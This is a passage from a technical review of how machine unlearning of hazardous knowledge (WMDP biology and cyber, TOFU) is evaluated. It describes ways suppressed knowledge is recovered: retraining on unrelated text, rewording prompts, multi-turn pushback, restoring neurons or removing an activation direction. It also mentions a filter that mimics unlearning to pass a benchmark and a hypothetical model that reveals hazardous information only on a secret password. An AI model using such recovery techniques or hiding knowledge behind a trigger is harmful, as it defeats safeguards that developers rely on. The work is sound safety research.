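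The filter also let through indirect questions about the real target. The share of facts that the model would reveal fell from 92% to 4% for questions naming Challenger, but it was 80% when indirect questions were included, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. The test is strict, since a fact counts as known if any one of several wordings brings it out. Peleg and colleagues built a training set with reversed questions and harmless uses of the same words, and it substantially improved every method they compared except RMU, for which the share was still 68%. This makes it doubtful that a more careful retain set would have preserved Zephyr-7B's knowledge of virology.

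The Challenger experiment probably exaggerates how crude the trigger is in the biology case. All of its forget questions contained the same name, which was an easy shortcut, but hundreds of biology papers share no single distinctive word. Pal and colleagues' figures are also evidence against a fixed list of trigger words. A random 5% of the articles contains only about 14% of the keywords in the full set, yet unlearning with that sample makes the model fail the test just as badly. Either a few very common terms occur in most of the questions, or the disruption spreads from the words in training to related ones. If it spreads, RMU would be a rough detector of a subject, which is closer to what Li and colleagues wanted.

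The benchmark can't distinguish forgetting from detection of its questions. Thaker and colleagues showed this by training a separate classifier to recognise WMDP questions and using it as a filter. The filter removed no knowledge from the model, but the biology score came out at about 32%, nearly the same as RMU's, while virology stayed close to 50%. The classifier had an unfair advantage because it was trained on half of the test questions, and a version trained on the papers recognised the questions no better than chance. The similar drop on the 122 withheld questions could also be explained by detection, since those questions presumably use much the same vocabulary as the public ones.

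A reaction to vocabulary or subject explains more of the evidence than redundancy does, including the keyword result and the damage to ordinary virology, which redundancy alone does not explain. On that reading, covering every dangerous fact in a forget set for RMU matters less than covering the words people might use to ask about them. Harmless questions that use those words are at risk however carefully someone picks the papers.

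The other 570 articles may still contribute something. Pal and colleagues took models that had unlearned the biology material with NPO and trained them on up to 600 unrelated examples. All the models regained some of the lost knowledge. When the new examples were school mathematics problems, the models unlearned on small subsets of the biology material regained it faster and more fully.

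## Unlearned knowledge that returns after rewording or retraining

There are three possible explanations if an unlearned model starts giving right answers again. Unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, and a new prompt or further training made it accessible. The model may have relearned the answer during the test, for example because the further training data contained it. Or the model may have guessed. Only the first explanation means that unlearning failed to remove something, since a model that never knew the answer could also learn it or guess it.

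Many tests can't distinguish between these explanations. If someone trains an unlearned model on virology papers and its virology score rises, it may have learned the answers from the papers. Guessing can also do much better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can infer an apparently erased fact from related facts it retains. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes genuine forgetting from suppressed behaviour.

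### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal and a test for it. The definition applies to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. It began in 1948, but if it had begun in 1949 and the training data had said so, the trained model's weights (its parameters) would be slightly different. Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning contain no information about which date was in the training data.

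Formally, let $Y$ be the right answer, treated as a random variable, let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training, and let $U$ be the unlearning process. Then $U$ fully removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Calculating this directly would mean training many models on alternative histories, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$. Because the facts are independent, retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the answers in $V$. It can only make the model more willing or able to answer questions of that kind. If accuracy on $V$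 rises well above chance, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

They ran the test on four datasets:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU: the general exam, regrouped into broad categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill such as working out what a piece of code returns.
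- Random Birthdays: invented people with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

For each dataset, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used four-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting one format. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and compared three methods: RMU, training to raise the loss on the forget facts while training normally on the retain set, and training on false versions of the facts. They counted only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

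They summarize the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format may help it too. For the three datasets the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

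This recovery rate doesn't start from zero, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 70%, a model that has lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is about 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so that model would still have regained most of the knowledge.

Retraining can recover knowledge even after strong unlearning. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the forgotten dates. They also retrained the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

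Because the birthdays were invented, the retraining test could be checked on models whose knowledge of them was known. It gave the correct result both when the knowledge was absent and when it was hidden. In the first check, a model that had never learned any of the birthdays was retrained on some of them ($T$) and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the others ($V$), so the retraining taught it very little about those. In the second, a model learned the birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them through changes to only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35% and returned to 83% after retraining.

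Deeb and Roger's test is narrower than the worry about weapons, though. They say it doesn't cover capabilities such as programming, because these can't easily be divided into independent pieces. The 88% figure is about facts, and the cleaned WMDP set leaves out the questions that depend most on skill.

### Why newly taught facts are easier to remove

Random Birthdays gave a different result from the other three datasets. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the models unlearned with those two methods scored below 35% on $V$, close to what a model that had never learned the birthdays could reach. Both methods seem to have actually removed most of the information.

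Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset) makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. That would also explain why RMU did worse here. The other methods train directly against the facts and may undo those changes, whereas RMU scrambles the activations and leaves most of the weights unchanged. In contrast, a fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents and be connected to much else that the model knows. Their suspicion rests on a single fine-tuned dataset.

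The researchers nearly missed the effect because the first version of their dataset accidentally included some names twice with different birthdays. With that version, retraining recovered the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, they corrected them, and retraining no longer recovered it. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, his account of the work, Roger concludes that studies which teach a model synthetic facts and then unlearn them probably overestimate how reliable unlearning is. Such studies are common because they give researchers full control over what the model knows. Success in them is weak evidence that unlearning would remove weapons knowledge, which models learn in pretraining.

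### Changing the prompt

Leakage tests avoid the problem of teaching the model again, since they involve no further training and the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, compared RMU with LLMU, a method based on training in reverse. They reworded questions, for example by replacing technical terms or turning the question into a poem, translated them into other languages, or put five answered questions from an unrelated school subject in front of them. Separately, they trained the unlearned models on ordinary web text. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions, in per cent:

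| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Most effective change of prompt | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

Doshi and Stickland report that changing the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. That figure comes from a model whose cybersecurity score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below random guessing. Scores this low mean the model often gives no valid answer, so a prompt that merely gets it to pick an answer will raise the score.

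Their figures for answered questions help separate the two effects. Llama 3 with LLMU at first answered only about 5% of the biology questions and got 59% of those right. With the best prompt it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right, so the prompt mostly made it answer more often. That accuracy is better than random guessing, but not much better than always picking the longest answer. For the RMU models, accuracy on answered questions was only 30–32% with the best prompts, which was barely changed for Llama 3 and down from 39% for Zephyr, so these prompts revealed little knowledge, if any.

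Training on web text gives far stronger evidence that the models still had the knowledge after unlearning. All four returned to roughly their original scores, well above what a model can get through test-taking shortcuts. Some of the web text may have been about biology, but it is very unlikely to have contained the answers to most of these specialised questions. Hidden knowledge is therefore the only plausible explanation for such a complete recovery.

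A partial recovery needs more cautious interpretation. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a similar experiment in which training on school mathematics problems raised WMDP scores for five of six unlearning methods. When its authors read the models' responses, only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The rest had contradictory reasoning or broken text. For one method, the general knowledge score also rose, so the training had probably repaired the model's ability to take tests.

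Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined 23 models that had unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They hid the lettered options, as O'Brien and colleagues had done. Fourteen of the models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, although some models scored close to 25% on the usual test.

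In some models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and suppressed right answers moved back into first place. Restoring neurons from the original model might have reintroduced part of the answer. In another experiment, however, the researchers only removed something. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in one common direction, and removing that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction shared by all the questions is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to individual questions.

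### What the 84.3% figure measures

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) announced a study of leakage, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues' *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Most of the study's authors are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The paper reports a "success rate" of 84.3% for recovering unlearned information. It uses TOFU, a dataset of invented authors, and does not test knowledge about weapons. The 84.3% comes from 40 questions about two of the invented authors.

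Gupta and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B facts about 200 invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. Without any retraining, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play or a claim to be doing academic research, and rewrote those that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. The success rate was 87.5% before unlearning. After unlearning, it was 72.8% for NPO and 84.3% for RMU, with the other two methods in between.

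The 84.3% figure is the share of responses that passed a low threshold for the worst of the four methods, not the share of the knowledge that came back. The scoring model also made mistakes. A person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three, the model had counted a false answer as a leak.

Some of the answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example is a model correctly saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which someone who had never heard of him might also guess. Running the same prompts on a model that had never learned about the authors would show how often guessing gives the right answer, which comparing the unlearned models with the model before unlearning does not.

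These methods still did badly, lowering the success rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points from its level before unlearning. Three of them had done very well on a standard measure of whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten authors. The contrast could come largely from scoring written answers instead of comparing probabilities. Clever prompts may not be the main reason, since even the most direct style succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time. Translating the questions into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, but that test counted words shared with a reference answer, a stricter measure that can miss a correct answer worded differently.

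### Asking again in the same conversation

People rarely ask a chatbot one question and leave. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested what happens when a user objects to an answer or simply asks the model to reconsider. They used the WMDP biology questions. These are some of their results for Llama 3, in per cent:

| Method | First answer | Second try after being told the first was wrong | After a request to reconsider | General knowledge (MMLU) |
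|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.9 | 48.9 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Training in reverse | 25.0 | 67.5 | 41.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 60.3 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 |

Telling a model that its answer is wrong leaves it only three options. A model guessing at random, and guessing again after each wrong answer, would therefore raise its total score from 25% to 50%. To account for this, the column for the second try covers only the questions the model first got wrong and leaves out its first choice, so guessing would score 33%. Two of the unlearned models scored much higher than that, and even higher than the original model, whose remaining questions were the ones it found hard.

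The knowledge was clearly still there, but the last column shows that the two models that recovered had also dropped to roughly the guessing level on general knowledge. They had lost the ability to answer exam questions of any kind, and a second attempt restored some of it. This changes what we can conclude about unlearning from the experiment. The scores after a request to reconsider, 41.5% and 47.8%, are less informative because they are close to the longest-answer rule's score.

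RMU looks much more stable, but this is partly because the model changed its choice only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, whereas the original model almost always did. Further training brings most of the knowledge back in RMU models, so a low score on the second try doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone.

Pan and Wang also held a conversation with each model before asking the test question. This recovered at most about ten points, and an unrelated conversation about sociology often helped Llama 3 as much as one about biology. For Zephyr, multiple-choice questions in the earlier conversation had the most effect. With one variant of NPO, its score rose from 25% to 35% after a conversation containing multiple-choice WMDP questions, but didn't rise when the same questions were open-ended. With RMU, Llama 3's general knowledge score fell from 55% to 23% after a conversation that touched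 on the forget material, so raising one hazardous topic in an ordinary conversation could make the model's later answers worse.

### Why harmless text can bring knowledge back

Benign relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a small amount of loosely related text can cause it. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. The obvious explanation is that the text restores the knowledge because it is on the same topic, and a later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this.

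Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that evidence. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When models received the same amount of training on every dataset, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Meaningless filler text in Latin restored the unlearned Harry Potter material about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

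They suspected that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic, and tested this with TOFU's invented authors. A model unlearned everything about ten authors, and the researchers then checked whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but those of different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

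$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of edits and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Similarity to the target questions averaged 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. At one setting of training in reverse, the different-author questions restored names after a few updates, while the same-author questions restored none, even though they included the names and could have taught them again. The different-author questions contained none of the forgotten names, and a model is very unlikely to guess an invented full name exactly. The remaining explanation is that the model still held the names after unlearning.

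Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. During unlearning, the model got worse at predicting the template much faster than at predicting the name. It had mainly lost the way such answers begin. Training on similar sentences restored the template, and the model then produced the name.

As a remedy, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Training then suppressed names and templates about equally, and with enough unlearning no names came back after retraining. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on the remaining authors instead of 0.16. Varied wording in a forget set can therefore matter as much as coverage of the facts.

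Sentence form can't explain every recovery. TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, but the research papers used to unlearn biology follow no such template. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, unlearning used plain sentences and retraining used multiple-choice questions, so the retraining wasn't simply restoring a format that unlearning had suppressed. Doshi and Stickland retrained on web text that resembled the test questions in neither topic nor form. A full explanation has to account for why almost any further training can restore the knowledge.

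### Unlearning designed to survive retraining

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers one. Its authors analysed the directions in which activations vary across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Minor directions vary much less and carry more of what is specific to individual texts. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern:

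$$\text{share of the change reversed along direction } k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$, $n$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a positive constant. The reversal is faster along directions with larger variance. The prediction assumes that the retraining data share the same dominant directions, which would help explain why the data don't have to contain the forgotten facts.

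The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, which pushes the change into the minor ones. It can be added to other methods. The best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that takes dominant directions out of the training updates themselves. The authors used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining, in per cent:

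| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. After retraining, the full combination kept only about 4% of the original model's margin over guessing in biology, 14% for the dates and 20% in cybersecurity, compared with 64%, 91% and 91% for RMU. It also lost at most 1.3 points of general knowledge. CIR contributes most of the improvement. MCU does little by itself on the WMDP questions, but adding it to CIR takes off a further three to nine points.

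The results show that unlearning can survive benign-looking retraining. It is harder to say whether the information is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. MCU deliberately moves the change away from directions that many texts share and towards directions specific to individual texts, so a low score after retraining could mean either that the facts are gone or that each is now hidden separately.

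Roger describes an extreme version of this problem, where a model resists fine-tuning but gives the hazardous information to anyone who includes a secret password in the prompt. The held-out-facts test would not detect the information, although it would clearly still be in the weights. He doesn't expect this resistance to last against a determined attacker, and he and Deeb had already defeated one method designed to produce it.

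Hiding knowledge, rather than removing it, might be enough for many purposes. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle but point out that people tend to overestimate resistance to clever prompts because it is hard to measure. The MCU experiments focus on retraining and leave such prompts to future work. A developer who wanted to rely on the method would need to test those prompts too, along with ways of recovering facts that work even when the facts aren't hidden in the same place.

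## Fictional authors and a known record of what the model learned

The most direct way to judge unlearning is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. For weapons knowledge, that means training a second large model from scratch. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the material. They trained existing models on facts about fictional authors, which the models could not have learned anywhere else. For comparison, they also trained fresh copies of the same models on the same data without the authors to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

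### How the authors were invented

GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, or 4,000 pairs. In a trial with 50 authors, it repeated patterns from its own training. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could guess such details without training on the dataset, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took title words from a list of real books. A model can still guess some details, such as the birthplace in Gupta and colleagues' main example, probably because the instructions still asked for a name that suited the birthplace.

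The benchmark has three versions, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. It also tests whether the model retains other knowledge, using questions on subjects increasingly distant from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

One of the scores, ROUGE, measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on the fictional authors and 0.98 after. A model that knows nothing about these authors can therefore score well above zero, because it still gets credit for overlapping words.

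### Comparing two models

The main measure of forgetting is the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model considers false and true answers:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the $\hat{a}_i$ are five false answers in the same format, such as "romance" instead of "historical fiction" for an author's genre. The exponents correct for answer length. The formula uses a paraphrase because training on the original wording inflates its probability. A model that has learned the fact usually has a low ratio.

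Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every forget question, in both the unlearned model and the model that was never trained on those questions. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They call the test's p-value "forget quality". A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

None of the four simple unlearning methods tested on the benchmark did well. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even after twice the usual training. With more authors, some models passed the test but had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish can pass because it assigns similar probabilities to true and false answers, much like a model that never learned the facts. The benchmark therefore also measures how much other knowledge the model keeps.

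Another weakness of the p-value is that it depends on the number of questions. The largest gap has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level with 40 questions (two authors), but only about 0.10 with 400 questions (20 authors). A model with the same amount of remaining knowledge could pass the small version and fail the large one. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning gets steadily harder as the TOFU forget set grows, and some of the added difficulty may come from the more sensitive test.

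Matching outputs may also not be enough. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one class of images and compared their activations with those of unlearned models. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 99% on the rest. But on the forgotten images, its activations had an average similarity of only 0.52 to those of the ten retrained models, while another retrained model scored 0.80. The original classifier scored 0.58, so by this measure unlearning moved the model further from one that never saw the images. These are small image models, and a difference in activations doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there, but the result shows that a test like TOFU's can miss large internal differences.

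### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

TOFU normally gives the unlearning method an exact list of what the model learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim and colleagues deliberately spoiled that list. They chose 20 authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five:

- facts that the model learned and the forget request included
- facts that the model learned but the request left out
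- facts that the model never learned but the request included anyway

They left out the other five questions about each author. The model also learned everything about the remaining 180 authors, who served as the retain set.

For unlearning they used gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. A gradient lists how much the loss (the model's prediction error on some data) would change if each parameter increased slightly. One step moves the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient $g_F$ of the forget set, by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, the effect on any other dataset $D$ is

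$$L_D(\theta + \eta g_F) - L_D(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also makes the model worse on $D$. If it is close to zero, $D$ is mostly unaffected. The approximation only holds for a small step, so Kim and colleagues recalculated it at every step and also measured the model's performance directly. These are the average probabilities that the model gave to the right answers:

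| Facts | Before unlearning | After 60 steps, some learned facts omitted | After 60 steps, never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The second column of results shows what the paper calls under-unlearning. The model's score on the omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but its score on facts about unrelated authors fell almost as far. Nearly all of the drop is therefore general damage, rather than forgetting that spread to the rest of what the model knew about each person. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues subtracted the increase in loss on the retain set from the increase on the omitted facts. The difference stayed near zero throughout, so if a person asked a company to delete five facts about them, the other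 five would still be in the model.

The last column shows the opposite error. Adding facts that the model never learned barely helped it forget the requested ones, but did much more damage to its knowledge of other authors. Further unlearning doesn't fully explain this damage. After 48 steps, this model still remembered the requested facts slightly better than the other model did after 60 (0.350 against 0.312), yet its score on the retain set had already fallen to 0.435. The effect on real authors is less clear. The probability of right answers about them fell from 0.058 to 0.004 with the added facts and stayed at about 0.06 without them, but ROUGE scores were similar for the two requests, at 0.750 and 0.776.

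The gradient for never-learned facts had a much larger inner product with the retain set's gradient than the gradient for learned facts did, which explains the damage. Kim and colleagues argue that an unlearning step on a never-learned fact has no specific memory to act on, so it disturbs what the model uses for all questions of this kind. The size of the gradient probably contributes too. At the model's output, the gradient for a correct token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$, so it is tiny for a fact the model has memorized and large for one it has never seen.

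Gradient ascent is a crude method that does nothing to protect the retain set, so a better method would probably do less damage. It's less obvious that a better method would also make forgetting spread to the omitted facts.

### Asking the model what it knows

The proposed remedy, a procedure called CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model five times for all the information it can give about a named person. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts, and follow-up questions cover details, such as the publication year of a book mentioned in a reply. The model then answers a question about each fact five more times, and CONFS drops facts that those answers contradict too often.

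For 20 TOFU authors, this produced 300 questions, compared with the 400 in the lessons. The 300 questions covered 37.8% of the lessons, and 43.0% of the questions matched something the model had been taught. When a model simply wrote question-and-answer pairs about each person, the figures were much lower, at 17.7% and 9.4%. The checking step can't remove every false fact, because a model may repeat the same one consistently. Kim and colleagues keep such facts on purpose, since the model would also include them in its answers to a user.

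Gradient ascent with this forget set lowered the average probability of right answers about the 20 authors to 0.372, while the average for the retain set was 0.621. With the actual lessons as the forget set, the figures were 0.303 and 0.331, so the imperfect list removed somewhat less knowledge of the 20 authors and preserved much more of the retain set.

This is hard to reconcile with the low coverage. If forgetting doesn't spread, the 62% of lessons missing from the list should have stayed at about 0.62, like the retain set. They alone would contribute about 0.39 to the average ($0.622 \times 0.621$), more than the measured 0.372. Either forgetting did spread or, more likely, the list covered more than the count indicates. The count leaves out lessons whose long answer is covered by several small questions together, and Kim and colleagues found at least part of the answer in the list for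 more than half of the missed lessons.

A model may also have learned facts that its answers leave out. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* looked for facts that would let a model work out a forgotten one. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from who their parents are. Reading names out of the model's middle layers revealed many such facts that were missing from its written answers. Asking by name would also fail with a model that reveals information only when given a password, as in Roger's example, or one that refuses to discuss the subject.

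The remedy is even less suitable for weapons knowledge. Kim and colleagues limit it to facts about named entities and say procedures would need a different approach. A complete answer would also be the kind of document Li and colleagues avoided writing when they made the WMDP questions.

### Small changes that undo a good score

Thaker and colleagues, whose altered WMDP questions showed that RMU is sensitive to certain words, also changed TOFU by putting two of its questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A model that had never learned about the first author made up an answer to that question and got the second right, which is the ideal behaviour.

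The unlearned models tended to treat both questions the same way. One trained to reply "I don't know" refused both. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts the model's input. In the published example, it missed the forgotten author and answered both questions correctly, though it more often refused both. Gradient ascent scored lower on ordinary retain questions but was much more stable when questions came in pairs. The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether a user asks one question at a time.

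Thaker and colleagues also showed that a filter can imitate unlearning on TOFU without changing the model. Almost every question or answer contains the author's full name, so a program can search for the forgotten names and replace the output with a refusal. The filter blocked 100% of the forget questions in the two smaller versions and 99.7% in the largest, and blocked none of the other questions. It missed one pair, which gave only a surname. Comparison with a never-taught model would reveal the filter, because such a model makes something up instead of refusing.

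ECO's success on WMDP had a similar cause. The testing software put a sentence naming the subject in front of each question, and the names of the harmless subjects often included the word "college". Without that sentence, ECO's classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance. Thaker and colleagues recommend questions that combine forgotten and retained material, and hidden test questions in formats that developers haven't seen. They would also call suppressing a general topic "censorship" or "alignment" instead of unlearning.

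### Easier and harder things to forget

The choice of what to forget can matter as much as the method. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced which connections inside a model contributed to each TOFU answer. They compared these patterns with those of facts that had proved easy or hard to unlearn. Answers to the hard ones depended more on connections in later layers. They used this comparison to build an easy and a hard forget set, and ran four methods with unchanged settings. The average forgetting score, where higher is better, was 57.8 for TOFU's usual forget set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. Forgetting the hard set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge. The 17-point gap between the easy and hard sets could hide a real difference between two methods tested on different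 facts.

Earlier work on image classifiers found a more fundamental problem, which is that a model can learn to recognise images left out of its training from the images that remain. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the 10% of training images that were hardest to forget. A classifier retrained without a random 10% of the images got 5.3% of the missing ones wrong, while one retrained without the hardest 10% got none of them wrong.

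The ranking of nine unlearning methods changed as well. On random images, SalUn, which trains the model on false labels, came closest to matching a retrained model, with an average gap of 1.9 percentage points. On the hardest images, it came sixth, with a gap of 24.5 points. SCRUB rose from last to second, but this doesn't show that it is good at erasing what the model learned. A retrained model still recognises the hardest images, so a method can match it by changing very little.

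*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that unlearning gets harder when the ideal result depends more on the retained data and when the comparison with retraining is stricter.

### From invented people to scientific knowledge

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. It suits that case well, though they acknowledge that it skips the problem of finding the right forget set. Weapons knowledge is learned in pretraining, which makes it harder to remove than facts added to a finished model. It differs from TOFU's facts in other ways that affect almost every result above.

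Each invented author has a name and 20 facts, most of which can't be worked out from facts about anyone else. Virology can't be separated as cleanly because its facts support one another. A model could lose a passage and still reconstruct its content, just as the retrained classifier recognised images it hadn't been trained on. Matching a model that never had the data is the right goal for a privacy request, even if that model can guess the answer. This may not be enough for weapons knowledge, because a model that can work out the answer is dangerous even if it was never taught it.

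The finding that forgetting doesn't spread is the least certain to carry over. Pal and colleagues found that 30 biology papers worked as well as 600, so the effect clearly extended beyond those 30 papers, though much of it may be a reaction to vocabulary. A small forget set may therefore lower biology scores broadly without removing the facts it left out, and there is no record of what the model learned to check this against.

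The damage from trying to unlearn facts the model never learned is more likely to carry over to forget sets made of whole research papers, at least for methods based on training in reverse. Research papers contain many details that a 7-billion-parameter model never memorized, and such a forget set includes them all. Testing this properly would require a record of which details the model knew beforehand. TOFU provides that record by design, but nobody has one for a model trained on the web.

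## Filtering biothreat text out of a language model's training data

Maini and colleagues used invented authors to avoid the expense of training large models from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, under a computing contract worth $476,000. The models differed mainly in how much biology text a filter had removed from their training data.

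They targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, the dual-use knowledge that WMDP's biology questions cover, instead of trying to define dangerous biology themselves.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

The models first trained on about 410 million English web documents (500 billion tokens). A final stage of 50 billion tokens added more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. Running even a small classifier over all this text would take a lot of compute, so the filter starts with a keyword search.

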